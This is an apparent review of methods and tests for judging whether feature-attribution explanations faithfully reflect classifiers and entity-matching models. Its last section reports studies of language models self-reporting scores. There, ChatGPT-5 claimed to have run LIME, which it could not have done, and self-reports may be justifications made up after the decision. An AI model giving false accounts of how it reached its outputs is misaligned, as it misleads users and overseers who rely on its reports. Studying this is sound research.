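Researchers can also test explanations on a model when they already know what its output depends on. The toy matcher is an extreme case because its formula fully describes what it computes. Eberle and colleagues ran such a test by training a network to count matching digits and checking whether BiLRP linked those digits.

Knowing a network's task doesn't guarantee that we know the reasons for its outputs, because the network can use a shortcut. The digit network was right almost every time, which makes a shortcut less likely, but knowing where the dog is in a photograph doesn't tell us whether a classifier used the dog or the lawn. Tests that check whether an explanation highlights the right object therefore measure plausibility, unless the tester has another way to rule out that the classifier relied on the background.

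### Why a correct total isn't enough

A complete explanation can still be unfaithful, because infinitely many lists of numbers have the right total. Pair A scores 0.8 more than an empty input. An explanation that gave 0.8 to the left-hand "sony" and zero to everything else would be complete but badly wrong, because the codes account for three quarters of the difference.

Completeness also doesn't guarantee a good baseline. When a placeholder replaced the words of pair A, the baseline also scored 0.9, and the four relevance scores, all zero, correctly added up to the difference of zero. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) point out in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that the guarantees of integrated gradients don't cover whether the baseline or the path was a good choice.

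### Why the tests conflict

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all rank explanations differently. Their example is a model with four on-off features that scores 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three explanations, using the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

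| Relevance scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores better on one test. Switching a feature on never lowers the model's score, so the disagreement between the tests doesn't depend on strange behaviour in the model.

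This proves that reversals are possible but doesn't measure how often they happen. A real reversal appears in Kavak and Wachinger's results on image classifiers, where gradient times input had a better average deletion score than the absolute gradient (0.199 against 0.280) but a worse insertion score (0.293 against 0.346).

Shanklin and colleagues think that requiring an explanation to be accurate is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation means, so they don't assume that one test must be right and the others wrong. A set of highlighted words could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that they are enough to produce it. Relevance scores could be predictions of what each change to the input would do, or just a ranking. They rewrite eight published tests in a common form and find that the tests differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original,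 what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results.

They advise choosing a test according to what the explanation is for, and justifying each of these choices. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

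If the purpose is to help applicants find errors or improve their position, this counts against ranking reasons by Shapley value. But ranking them by the effect of changing one factor can fail too. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so both problems score zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open.

### Inputs the model has never seen

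Removal tests share a problem with LIME, because deleting words produces text unlike the classifier's training data. If every listing in a matcher's training data had a product code, the matcher's score for a listing without one is partly arbitrary.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Since the new model has learned from altered images, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, networks retrained on images with a random 90% of the pixels removed still had over 60% accuracy. Removing the pixels ranked highest by several popular methods, including integrated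 gradients, reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels.

The drawback of ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained model, not the one being explained. Suppose a product matcher relies only on product codes, in a catalogue where matching products also have matching prices. Without the codes, a retrained matcher could learn to use the prices, and its accuracy would hardly fall. ROAR would then give a low score to an explanation that correctly attributed the original matcher's decisions to the codes alone.

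*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026, proposes to train the model on altered inputs in the first place. It sets two conditions for faithful scores. Agreement means that the scores predict the effects of a given set of changes to within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\text{observed change} - \text{predicted change}| \le \xi$$

Validity means that training prepared the model for the changes made to its input. Steerling-8B, the paper's model, was trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word meets this condition. Its word scores are integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline.

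This answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs well, but leaves two gaps. First, integrated gradients computes gradients at blended inputs, such as 30% word and 70% mask, while in training every position held either a word or a mask. Second, its scores don't directly predict the effect of masking one word. On pair A, it gives each code a score of 0.3, but removing one code lowers the match score by 0.6, so the two agree for single removals only if the tolerance is at least 0.3.

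The paper's four interpretability metrics don't establish whether word scores are faithful, because they all concern concepts, the topics through which Steerling routes its predictions. Concept explanations match the model's computation exactly at the last step, because each output there is a sum of concept contributions and a remainder. Labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of these terms.

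During the main training run, the share of words hidden by masks rose towards 80%, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The developers blame the masking schedule for the drop.

### Sanity checks

Some methods produce nearly the same explanation regardless of what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer, and checked whether the explanations changed. They also compared explanations of normally trained models with explanations of models trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradients changed when the weights did, but guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized.

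For matchers, a method that highlights every word the two records share would fail this check. It would give pair A the same explanation even if the toy matcher's weights were swapped to 0.6 for the brand and 0.2 for the code. The explanation would look sensible in both cases, so a sensible appearance is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

There are two main replies. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of tasks confounded the original comparison. They use simpler tasks to show that some of the failures may come from the tasks rather than the methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Strong signals from those lower layers still tend to dominate the output, so even a faithful explanation should change only partly. They also show that uninformative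 random scores pass the test easily.

A method that fails may therefore be worth re-examining, and passing is only weak evidence that a method is faithful. Kavak and Wachinger ran a related check that keeps the model fixed and changes which class the method explains. Guided backpropagation's maps for the correct class and a random other class had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. Its top-scoring pixel still lay inside the object in 84% of images, but its faithfulness correlation was almost exactly zero.

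### What complete and linear scores can't tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular scores can be useless for answering simple questions about a model. The result covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

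Two classifiers can respond differently to a change in the input and still get the same relevance score. Suppose two spam filters look only at the share of capital letters. Both output 0.1 for an email without capitals and 0.5 for an email with 30% capitals. The first filter's output rises steadily with the share of capitals, while the second's peaks at 20% and then falls. If the baseline is an email without capitals, completeness requires both explanations of the 30% email to give capitals a relevance score of 0.4, the difference between the two outputs. But slightly fewer capitals would lower the first filter's output and raise the second's.

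Linearity extends this to models with many features, because the same ambiguity can arise for each feature in a sum. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". They judge the test by its worst result over all the models that fit each behaviour. A user who ignores the explanation and answers "falling" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ for falling models and $1-p$ for rising ones. The theorem shows that complete and linear scores can't guarantee a better result than this random guessing.

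The result has conditions:

- The feature must be continuous or at least take many values, so that it makes sense to ask about small changes.
- The baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The model must belong to a family flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther off. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

It therefore applies to a numeric price, but not directly to a word that is either present or absent. A similar ambiguity exists for words, though. Consider three matchers, each of which adds 0.2 to the match score when both copies of "sony" are present:

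| When the matcher adds to the score | Shapley value of each "sony" | Effect of deleting one "sony" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 if both copies are present | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 for each copy | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 if at least one copy is present | 0.1 | 0 |

The Shapley values are identical, so they can't tell a user whether deleting a word will matter.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that researchers make this kind of inference in practice. In a study of clinical trials, the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' measured survival. A score near zero doesn't imply that, because a model can return to its baseline value and still be sensitive to small changes.

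The theorem limits what users can infer from attribution scores. SHAP and integrated gradients do satisfy completeness and linearity, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem also does not rule out simpler tools. The gradient correctly gives the effect of a very small change, and for larger changes Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. For a matcher, that means making the edit and checking the new match score.

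### Measurements from 2026

Some developers of image explanations have tried to fix integrated gradients with generative models. These replace the black baseline image with noise matched to the input, and the straight line with a curved path of more realistic images. Kavak and Wachinger changed these ingredients one at a time, on three image collections and two classifiers, and scored the results with nine metrics. They found no consistent gain from the generative parts:

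| Version of integrated gradients | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black baseline, straight line | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.02 |
| Generated path from matched noise (better of two generators) | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.07 |
| One random noise image, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.07 |
| Average over 16 random noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.21 |

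Most of the benefit came from dropping the black baseline, which gives dark pixels no relevance because they already match it. Averaging over 16 noise images ranked first among 15 methods on seven of the nine metrics, but its faithfulness correlation was only 0.21. The removal tests filled missing pixels with the average colour of the training images, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies to these figures too. Text has no obvious counterpart to random pixel noise, so the noise baseline may not carry over to matchers.

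Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP scores predict the effects of changes inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the internal state of GPT-2 Small, an early model, into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They trained a small classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's predictions. Then they strengthened the features one at a time and measured how much each change shifted GPT-2's output towards the word "wonderful" relative to "awful".

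Across 116 features, the size of a feature's SHAP score had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of its measured effect, depending on the type of classifier. The correlations for direction were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. A user could therefore learn a little from the scores about which features matter, but not the direction of their effects. SHAP agreed much better with two gradient methods than any of the three did with the measured effects.

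Part of this failure may come from the setup. SHAP explained the small classifier, but the effects were measured on GPT-2's predictions. The classifier may use information that GPT-2 does not use to predict a word. The scores were also averages over many reviews. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used separate scores for each review and counted only active features, the correlation for direction became positive, but it was only 0.09 to 0.14.

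Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. After they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. After they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance, although GPT-2 itself had responded in the expected direction to 77% of the deletions. They suspect that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little for the scores to detect.

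## How faithful are explanations of matching models?

Explanations of matching models are at best roughly faithful. In the most direct test, Barlaug made one to three edits to a pair of records and compared the new match score with the one predicted from the explanation. For matches on a small BERT matcher, LEMON had the lowest error of the five methods tested, but its error still averaged 44% of the change it predicted. Other tests remove the words or fields with the highest scores and check whether the matcher's decisions get worse. Methods designed for entity matching usually beat LIME and SHAP in these tests, but the results are weak evidence about non-matches, which make up most candidate pairs.

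### Faithful to the matcher, not to the records

An explanation of a match should reflect how the matcher reached its decision, even when the match is wrong. Suppose the toy matcher compares "sony dsc100" with "sony dsc100 case", a listing for the camera's case. The records share a brand and a code, so the pair scores 0.9 and the matcher wrongly predicts a match. A faithful explanation gives the code 0.6, the brand 0.2 and "case" zero. The zero shows that the matcher ignores the word that distinguishes the two products. A negative score for "case" would look more sensible but hide this error.

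For a non-match, faithfulness also depends on which edit the relevance score is supposed to predict. Suppose an explanation of pair B ("sony dsc100" and "nikon d5") gives "dsc100" a relevance score of −0.6. This is wrong if it is meant to predict the effect of removing the word, because the model gives the pair a match score of 0.1 with or without it. But the relevance score is right if it means that the other record lacks the word, because copying "dsc100" into that record raises the match score to 0.7 and changes the decision to a match.

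LEMON avoids this ambiguity by giving "dsc100" two numbers, 0 for removing it and 0.6 for copying it. Most methods give a word only one number, and most tests check that number by removing the word. This can work for some matchers, such as WYM, where an unmatched word usually has a negative impact, so removing it raises the match score. For a matcher like the toy one, however, a removal test can't distinguish a good explanation of a non-match from a useless one.

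### Predicting the effect of a few edits

Barlaug's test takes the sizes of the scores literally, as infidelity does. He made one, two or three random edits, which were removals for most methods and could also be additions for LEMON and Landmark, and calculated

$$\text{perturbation error} = \frac{\text{average of } |\text{actual change} - \text{predicted change}|}{\text{average total size of the predicted changes}}$$

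Without the division, a method could do well by giving every word a score near zero. An error of 1 means that the predictions are off by an amount as large as the predictions themselves.

He used up to 500 matches and 500 non-matches from each of 13 datasets, and let every method explain one record at a time. These are the averages over the datasets (lower is better):

| Matcher | Pairs | LEMON | LIME | Landmark | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
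|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magellan random forest | matches | 0.35 | 0.40 | 2.15 | 1.76 | not run |
| Magellan random forest | non-matches | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.53 | 1.71 | not run |
| DeepMatcher | matches | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.14 | 0.73 | not run |
| DeepMatcher | non-matches | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.74 | not run |
| BERT-Mini | matches | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| BERT-Mini | non-matches | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
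| RoBERTa | matches | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 1.15 | not run |
| RoBERTa | non-matches | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.98 | not run |

No method has a low error. Barlaug expected this, because all of them assume that the effects of separate edits simply add up.

LEMON's lead over LIME is small. For matches on BERT-Mini, much of it comes from the companies dataset, where LIME's error was 1.20 and LEMON's was 0.53. Without that dataset, the average errors are 0.47 for LIME and 0.43 for LEMON. On DeepMatcher, LIME did as well as LEMON for matches and clearly better for non-matches, though LIME had to predict only the effects of removals, while LEMON had to predict those of additions too.

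Explaining one record at a time made less difference than the toy example suggests. When Barlaug had LEMON explain both records together, its error for matches on BERT-Mini rose only from 0.44 to 0.47. One possible reason is that a few random removals rarely include both copies of the same word, so the test rarely shows how the two copies interact.

### Why SHAP does badly on this test

The test suits LIME and LEMON, so the large gap between SHAP and LIME doesn't show that SHAP's scores are wrong. Barlaug's versions of LIME and LEMON learn from copies of the input with at most five words or a fifth of the words removed, whichever is greater. The test's one to three edits fall inside that range. Kernel SHAP also learns from copies with nearly everything removed.

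Suppose a matcher returns 0.9 if all five words of the left-hand record have a counterpart in the right-hand record, and 0.1 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is 0.16, and the five values correctly add up to the difference of 0.8. Removing any single word lowers the score by 0.8, so a LIME surrogate fitted to single-word removals gives each word 0.8, for a total of 4. With equal numbers of one-, two- and three-word removals, the perturbation error is 1.5 for the Shapley values and 0.5 for LIME.

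One of Barlaug's results fits this account. SHAP's error for matches on BERT-Mini fell from 1.00 to 0.72 when he had it score groups of consecutive words, so that three removals could take away more of the record. LIME and LEMON are still the better choice for predicting a small edit.

Landmark's errors have other causes. Its average error of 2.15 on the random forest includes errors of 7.01 and 5.40 on two dirty datasets. Barlaug suspects that Landmark samples copies that differ too much from the original, and that the words it adds often end up in the wrong field when the data is dirty. He also thinks the random forest's score changes more abruptly than a neural matcher's when several fields change together.

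A method can give stable scores without being faithful. Barlaug computed each explanation twice with different random copies and compared the results. SHAP was the most stable method overall, despite its high perturbation error, and Landmark was the least stable. LEMON was about as stable as LIME, even though LEMON also samples where to insert words.

### Landmark's own test

In the first Landmark paper, Baraldi and colleagues got more favourable results with a logistic regression matcher. They sampled 100 matches and 100 non-matches from each of 12 datasets and reported two measures of how reliably an explanation represents the matcher, its accuracy and its mean absolute error. Averaged over the datasets, the results are:

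| Pairs | Method | Accuracy (higher is better) | Mean absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Landmark | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Matches | LIME | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Non-matches | Landmark, with added words | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Non-matches | Landmark, without added words | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Non-matches | LIME | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Non-matches | Mojito, copy mode | 0.04 | 0.45 |

For matches, holding one record fixed clearly helped. For non-matches, Landmark's usual version, which adds words, had a lower mean absolute error than LIME on 10 of the 12 datasets but a higher accuracy on only four. Landmark did slightly better on average on both measures without the added words, so this test gives no clear sign that they make the explanation more faithful.

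Mojito's copy mode did very badly. It learns from copies in which whole fields have been replaced, so its scores may poorly predict what happens when individual words change.

### Non-matches need a test that adds words

An explanation can have a low perturbation error without identifying what would turn a non-match into a match. For non-matches on DeepMatcher, LIME had a lower error than LEMON (0.41 versus 0.56). But in Barlaug's test with simulated users who tried to flip the decision, LIME scored 0.13 and LEMON 0.77. LIME was better at predicting the effects of removals, but these seldom mattered for flipping the decision.

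When Barlaug gave Landmark fewer altered copies of company records to learn from, the changes it suggested flipped the decision more often, but its perturbation error became so large that he rejected this as a practical option. The surrogate had overfitted, and its overconfident predictions happened to be right more often about flips.

In *Effective Explanations for Entity Resolution Models*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2022) illustrate a test that adds evidence instead of removing it. They took three pairs of Abt-Buy listings that describe the same product but that one of three matchers had rejected. For each explanation method, they copied the values of the highest-scoring fields from one record into the other. If those fields had caused the rejection, the match score should rise.

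| Matcher | Original score | After CERTA's edit | After Landmark's edit | After Mojito's edit | After SHAP's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepER | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepMatcher | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Ditto | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.15 | 0.002 |

CERTA's edits raised the score the most for all three pairs and flipped two of the decisions. This is the right kind of test for a non-match, but three pairs are too few to generalize from.

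The Ditto result is also odd. CERTA and Landmark both chose the name and description, but CERTA chose them in the Buy listing and Landmark in the Abt listing. Copying either set produces two records with the same name and description, yet one edited pair scored 0.99 and the other 0.008. If the published scores are correct, the result depends on which listing's text the test copies as well as on which fields.

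### Removing the highest-scoring fields

The main faithfulness test for CERTA works by removal. Teofili and colleagues masked the fields of each pair in order of their scores, highest first, until 10%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the fields were gone. At each step they measured the matcher's F1 on the whole test set. As with other deletion curves, a smaller area under the curve is better. Some of the results for Ditto are:

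| Dataset | CERTA | Landmark | Mojito | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abt-Buy | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Fodors-Zagats | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Walmart-Amazon | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| iTunes-Amazon | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| iTunes-Amazon, dirty | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

CERTA had the smallest or joint smallest area on 11 of the 12 datasets. On the clean version of iTunes-Amazon, the order of removal hardly mattered, probably because matching songs agree in many fields.

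CERTA also came first or tied for first on 10 datasets each for DeepER and DeepMatcher. (The paper reports 11 for DeepMatcher, but its table shows Mojito and SHAP ahead of CERTA on the dirty version of iTunes-Amazon.) Averages for these two matchers would be unreliable because the DeepMatcher values seem to use a scale from 0 to 100, and one DeepER value is 21.49 while the rest are below 1.

### What F1 misses

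An F1 curve is a poor test of explanations of non-matches. None of these papers discusses this problem, but it follows from the definition of F1, which ignores correctly rejected pairs. Suppose a matcher correctly classifies 100 pairs, 10 of which are matches. If masking turns the 10 matches into non-matches, F1 falls from 1 to 0. The other 90 pairs have no effect as long as the matcher still rejects them after masking, which it usually does. The curve would then look the same even if the explanations of those 90 pairs were random.

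F1 also compares the matcher's decisions with the true labels, whereas a faithful explanation only has to reflect how the matcher decides. In the example of the camera and its case, the toy matcher predicts a match because of the shared code. Removing the code turns this false match into a correct non-match, so F1 rises and the explanation that correctly identifies the cause of the error gets a worse result. The effect should be small for an accurate matcher, but it could matter for one that makes many mistakes. Comparing the new decisions with the matcher's original ones would avoid this problem.

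### Do CERTA's scores track the matcher's confidence?

Teofili and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to predict the match score from the explanation's scores alone. For Ditto, the average error over the 12 datasets was 0.110 with CERTA's scores, 0.114 with SHAP's, 0.139 with Landmark's and 0.182 with Mojito's. The errors for CERTA and SHAP are nearly equal. The published figures may contain a copying error, because the four values for DeepMatcher on dirty DBLP-ACM are identical to those for Ditto on dirty Walmart-Amazon.

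This test is weak evidence of faithfulness in any case. If an explanation gave every field the match score, the regression could predict that score almost perfectly, but the explanation would not show which field mattered.

CERTA saves time by assuming that copying extra fields never undoes a flip. Teofili and colleagues checked the decisions that CERTA had inferred this way on five datasets and found that between 1% and 4% were wrong. The assumption cut the number of matcher runs by about half for records with three fields, and from 510 to about 45 for the largest records.

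### Removing words in both orders

In the WYM paper, Baraldi and colleagues compared the effects of removing a pair's most relevant decision units, its least relevant ones, or random ones. Removing the most relevant units lowered WYM's F1 by up to 60% on some datasets. On Abt-Buy, Amazon-Google and both versions of Walmart-Amazon, F1 dropped after they removed a single unit. Removing the least relevant units changed little, and on most datasets F1 rose slightly.

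The results suggest that WYM's impact scores identify units that its decisions depend on. Explanations of non-matches can affect these results, because removing unmatched words can make WYM predict a match and so create false positives.

The slight rise in F1 may come from how the units were chosen. Baraldi and colleagues define the most relevant units as those with high positive impact in "records describing matching entities" and those with high negative impact in the others. This wording suggests they used the true labels, not WYM's predictions, to decide which units to remove. If so, removing the "least relevant" units deletes evidence against the correct answer, which would correct some mistakes. Part of the gap between the curves would also come from knowing the labels, because removing the "most relevant" units deletes evidence for the correct answer.

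Benassi and colleagues removed groups of words in both orders and calculated a degradation score, the area between the two F1 curves, so higher is better. They tested BERT matchers on 12 datasets, with 100 pairs from each, half of them matches. They also scored each group in two ways, by running LIME on whole groups and by averaging LIME's scores for the words in the group:

| Source of the groups | LIME run on whole groups | Average of the word scores |
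|---|---|---|
| CREW | 0.573 | 0.481 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.397 |
| GMASK | 0.314 | 0.206 |
| Mojito | 0.238 | 0.197 |

The 0.444 is for an adapted version of LIME. Benassi and colleagues clustered LIME's words by their scores, using the OPTICS algorithm, so that it would have groups to remove. They then scored LIME's groups and CREW's groups in the same way, so the difference between 0.444 and 0.573 reflects how the words were grouped. It is evidence that CREW's groups fit the matcher's behaviour better, but not that CREW improves on LIME's way of scoring. Group size could also contribute to the difference, since each removal deletes more of the evidence if CREW's top groups contain more words.

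Running LIME on whole groups gave better results than averaging the word scores from any of the four methods, because averaging can understate the effect of removing a whole group. In Pair A, LIME at its default settings gives each "dsc100" about 0.37, so the average is also about 0.37, but removing both copies lowers the match score by 0.6.

Using equal numbers of matches and non-matches reduces the problem with F1 but doesn't eliminate it. A perfect matcher's F1 falls from 1 to 0 if it starts to reject every match, but only to 0.67 if it starts to accept every non-match. If removing parts of the input doesn't change the predictions for non-matches, their explanations still have no effect on the score.

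### Are the top five units enough?

Baraldi and colleagues also tested whether the most important units are sufficient for the decision. They kept only the top one to five units of each pair, ran the matcher again, and counted how often it made the same decision as on the complete pair. Unlike F1, this measure compares the matcher with itself, so a wrong decision counts in the same way as a right one. They tried four settings:

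- WYM explained by its own impact scores
- WYM explained by LIME
- Ditto explained by LIME
- Ditto explained by LEMON, with single words as units

WYM with its own scores kept its original decision most often in almost all the comparisons. Ditto did significantly better on the beer dataset, which has only 91 test pairs, and the two were about equal on the restaurant dataset. The results appear as curves without a table of values, so the size of WYM's advantage is hard to state precisely.

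Baraldi and colleagues conclude that LIME and LEMON explain Ditto less well than WYM's own scores explain WYM, and that Ditto is therefore not the best choice when explanations are crucial. But the two models differ, and Ditto may need more words to reach a decision, in which case even a perfect explanation of Ditto would do worse on this test. The fair comparison is between the two explanations of WYM, because the matcher is the same, and WYM's own scores do better there too.

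Even this comparison may be unequal, because a decision unit can contain two words. On pair A, the best single decision unit is the pair of "dsc100"s, which the toy matcher scores at 0.7, still a match. The best single word is one "dsc100", which scores 0.1 because it has nothing to match. If LIME's top five units were single words, WYM could keep up to twice as many words, and each pair it kept would include both matching words.

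WYM also has an advantage by design. When its final classifier is a logistic regression, the prediction depends on the sum of the units' impact scores, so the units with the largest scores are likely to preserve it.

A matcher may also reject a pair by default when given only a few words. Every explanation of a non-match then looks sufficient, as on pair B, which could inflate the results for real matchers. Only 9.4% of the pairs in Walmart-Amazon are matches, so a matcher that rejected every shortened pair would still repeat about 90% of its original decisions if those were mostly correct. Separate results for matches and non-matches would show how much of the score comes from these default rejections.

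### Results depend on the test and the matcher

In all five papers, the developers' own method performed best overall in their tests. Landmark beat LIME for matches in its own paper, but Barlaug found that Landmark had a higher error than LIME on all four matchers. Mojito did about as well as Landmark on Ditto in the test by Teofili and colleagues, but came last in the one by Benassi and colleagues.

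The results could still all be right, because different tests can rank the same explanations differently, as Shanklin and colleagues showed. WYM's top-five test depends only on which units score highest, while Barlaug's test depends on the sizes of the scores. A method that ranks units well but scales their scores badly would pass WYM's test and fail Barlaug's.

The faithfulness of an explanation also depends on the matcher. For matches, Landmark's perturbation error was 2.15 on the random forest and 0.86 on RoBERTa, so results for one matcher don't reliably apply to another. The neural matchers in these tests date from 2018 to 2023, before language models could match records well from a written instruction.

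Teofili and colleagues (2026) use CERTA and LEMON to explain the decisions of three language models, and score whole fields as well as single words. To test faithfulness, they again mask the highest-scoring features and measure how far the matcher's performance falls. The result therefore still depends partly on whether the matcher was right, and the test still removes evidence when the decision being explained is a non-match.

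## Can a language model report its own scores?

A language model can score each field or word in the same response as its decision, but in the main test on entity matching, these scores were clearly less faithful than those from CERTA or LEMON. Recent models also rarely mention a suggestion that changed their answer, although training can make their reports much more accurate. Their explanations do, however, help predict how they will answer similar questions.

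### Scores from a single response

The main reason to want self-reported scores is that they take less computation. A self-report needs only one response, while post hoc methods need hundreds or thousands of model runs per explanation, which takes a lot of computation with a large language model. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) attributes the lack of research on SHAP scores for language models used as classifiers to this computational burden.

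Teofili and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether two records match, score every field or word, and suggest an edit that would flip the decision. The prompts defined the score but did not say how to calculate it. One version gave only these instructions, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third added ten solved examples with explanations.

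Seven of the ten datasets were existing benchmarks. The models may have seen these in training, so the team also made three new ones: fictional books, fictional car parts, and FakER, a stress test whose records have 105 fields each.

They measured faithfulness with the removal test they had used for CERTA, where a smaller area under the F1 curve is better. These are the averages for fields:

| Source of the scores | ChatGPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
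|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report, plain instruction | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Self-report, step-by-step reasoning | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Self-report, solved examples | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| LEMON | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| CERTA | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

For words, self-reports averaged 0.13 to 0.29, and both post hoc methods again stayed below 0.1. Every comparison between a self-report and a post hoc method was statistically significant.

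Including FakER makes the self-reports look worse than they are on ordinary records. Without it, ChatGPT-5's average for fields with solved examples falls from 0.15 to 0.09, LEMON's to 0.05 and CERTA's to 0.01. The order stays the same, but the gaps are smaller. The post hoc methods also did poorly on FakER, with areas of up to 0.18 for CERTA and 0.35 for LEMON.

On average, 71 to 83% of the self-reported edits to fields flipped the decision, compared with 84 to 91% for MINUN and 100% for CERTA. CERTA reaches 100% by design because it searches for an edit that flips the decision, while a model that answers in one response can't test an edit before suggesting it.

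### Different prompts, different rankings

A model that accurately reports which fields it used should rank them in the same order whatever the prompt. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two prompts was 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5, 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude, and 0.29 to 0.66 for Llama. The prompt could also greatly change faithfulness. On the restaurant dataset, Llama's field scores had an area of 0.90 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.04 with solved examples.

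Field and word scores hardly agreed. Teofili and colleagues averaged the scores of the words in each field and compared the resulting ranking with the model's own field scores. The average correlations were between 0.02 and 0.09.

Some of this disagreement comes from the averaging. Suppose a title has ten words, and a product code scores 0.6 while the other nine words score zero. The brand field has one word, which scores 0.2. The averages are 0.06 for the title and 0.2 for the brand, so the brand ranks first even though the title's total score is three times as high. CERTA's field and word scores had the same problem, with average correlations of only 0.15 to 0.35.

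### How the models said they had computed the scores

In a longer version of the paper, Teofili and colleagues asked each model how it had arrived at its scores and collected 20 answers per model.

Claude consistently described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said that it had not run LIME itself. The rule gave positive scores to fields that differed between the records and negative scores to fields that agreed, with larger scores for fields that usually distinguish one product from another. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and quoted the formula for its kernel, but in several answers it described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders" or said they came from simple rules. Llama named different methods for different records, including word similarity, LIME and giving every field a score of zero.

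ChatGPT-5's claim can't be true, because LIME needs many runs of the model and ChatGPT-5 had produced only one response. Claude's account is more believable, but it is also a self-report and could be just as unreliable as the scores.

If Claude did follow its rule, the removal test would be unfair to it on matches. In pair A ("sony dsc100" twice), the brand and the code both match, so both would get negative scores, and the code's would be lower because it is more distinctive. The test removes the highest scores first, so it would remove the code after the brand, even though Claude had correctly treated the code as more important.

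### Are self-reports worse when the decision is wrong?

Claude's self-reports seemed much less faithful when its decision was wrong. The area for wrong decisions was 0.47 higher than for correct ones with the plain instruction, 0.48 higher with step-by-step reasoning and 0.09 higher with solved examples. The difference was at most 0.05 for the other two models and about zero for CERTA. Teofili and colleagues suggest that models may be making up a justification after deciding, and that difficult pairs may cause both errors and poor explanations.

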